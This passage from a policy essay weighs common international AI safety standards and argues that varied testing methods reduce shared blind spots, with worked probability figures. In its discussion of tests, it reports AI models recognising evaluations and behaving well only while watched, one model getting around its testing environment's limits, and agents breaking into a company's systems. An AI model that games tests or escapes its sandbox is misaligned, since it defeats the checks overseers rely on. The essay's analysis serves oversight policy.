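Common minimum safety rules might impose one society's values on every other. The joint test ran into a small version of this problem. Canada's reviewers translated the requests into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether a model would help someone break copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping was legal there.

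Leibo and colleagues would expect such problems in any list of supposedly neutral principles. They use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed norms of a particular community, and "thin" morality, such as a general rule against causing harm. In their view, anyone who writes thin rules brings in assumptions from their own thick morality. Even survival has no agreed meaning, because people differ over which parts of human life matter most and what they would sacrifice to protect them. Many cultures put some sacred values above survival.

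Governments already disagree about what counts as a safety risk. TC260's list of safety risks includes countries that use export controls to cut others off from chips and software, while American officials describe the same controls as protecting security. The EU's concern with "harmful manipulation" could cause a similar dispute, because governments may disagree about whether something is public education or propaganda.

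The best reply is to keep the floor narrow enough that countries with different values can all accept it. The conventions against biological and chemical weapons work this way, since their members disagree about religion, property and the role of the state. Leibo and colleagues allow for such rules. They treat the widespread condemnation of war crimes as a practical principle people built so they could live together, not necessarily a timeless truth. A rule that no model may help someone make a pandemic pathogen could have the same status. The floor would not cover copyright, insults or political speech, where the joint test suggests local judgement is needed anyway.

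Even a narrow rule would leave some cultural and political disagreement. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen also helps people make vaccines. If every model refused advanced questions about viruses, a country with hundreds of virologists would lose little, but a country with frequent outbreaks and few experts might lose a lot. The second country's government could share the goal of preventing pandemics and still object to which questions the models refuse. Giving approved laboratories access to a less restricted model would ease the problem, though someone would have to decide which laboratories to approve.

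"Human control" is also ambiguous. A rule that AI must obey people does not specify which people, so a dictator could fully comply with the rule by using a model that obeys only the dictator. A minimum standard against loss of control would therefore do nothing by itself to prevent lock-in or a coup.

### The same blind spot everywhere

Uniform rules create a different risk if the test behind them is faulty. A good common standard makes each system less likely to fail, but every system that passes may have the same undetected flaw. If all nine participants in the joint test had relied on the automated judge, they would have tended to approve answers that gave harmful help after a warning.

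Models can also learn to recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the research group Apollo. The model often remarked that it was being evaluated, so Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave outside a test. If developers train many models to pass the same famous test, those models might behave well only during that test.

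Uniform refusals can hinder defence. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face turned to China's GLM-5.2 when investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. GLM-5.2's weak safeguards can also help attackers, but Hugging Face would have had fewer options if every model had refused the same questions.

Countries could partly solve this by using the same list of forbidden outcomes but testing for them in different ways. Suppose two regions each run one AI system, and there is a 10 per cent chance that both systems have the same dangerous flaw, perhaps because they were built from the same base model. A system fails if it has the flaw and its region's test misses it.

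At first each region has its own rules and its own test, which detects the flaw 60 per cent of the time. The two tests make mistakes independently. Each system has a 4 per cent chance of failing (10 per cent times 40 per cent), and the chance that both fail is 1.6 per cent (10 per cent times 40 per cent times 40 per cent).

The regions then adopt a common list and pool their money to develop a better test, which detects the flaw 80 per cent of the time. Each system's chance of failing halves to 2 per cent. But because both regions now use the same test, a flaw missed in one system is also missed in the other, and the chance that both fail rises to 2 per cent.

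If they keep the common list but develop two different tests, each as good as the shared one, the chance that both systems fail drops to 0.4 per cent. The table also includes a version in which each system must pass both tests before release.

| Arrangement | Each system fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, two mediocre tests | 4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Common list, one good test | 2% | 2% | 2% |
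| Common list, a different good test in each region | 2% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Common list, each system must pass both good tests | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Using a different test in each region, instead of one shared test, makes joint failure less likely but makes it more likely that at least one system fails. As in the two-system formula, the better choice depends on which kind of catastrophe would do more harm. Requiring every system to pass both tests lowers both risks and so avoids the trade-off.

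The opposite policy, in which each region accepts any system that has passed either test, would be more dangerous than sharing a single test. A developer that failed in one region could apply in the other, so a system would have a 3.6 per cent chance of reaching both regions with the flaw. Trade negotiators often favour such mutual recognition because it saves companies money.

Using different tests helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. Suppose half of each good test's misses happen because the system recognises that someone is testing it, and a system that recognises one test also recognises the other. The chance that a flawed system passes both tests then rises from 4 to about 11 per cent, and the chance of failure in the last row of the table from 0.4 to about 1.1 per cent. Two regions would gain more from combining different methods, for example questioning the model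 and inspecting its internal workings, than from writing two sets of questions.

Governments have begun to test each other's models. In August 2026 the British institute found that China's Kimi K3 could get around the limits of its testing environment, according to The Straits Times. The institute didn't need China's permission because Moonshot had published the model's weights. Chinese testers can't do the same with a closed American model unless its developer gives them access. China's security minister has named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to the country's infrastructure.

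Requiring two tests also gives each region a way to block the other's products. If each test wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe systems and the mistakes are independent, requiring both would block 19 per cent of safe systems. A government might also fail a foreign model to protect a local company. Both problems are easier to manage if the second test covers only the short list of catastrophic outcomes and testers must show the developer evidence for a rejection.
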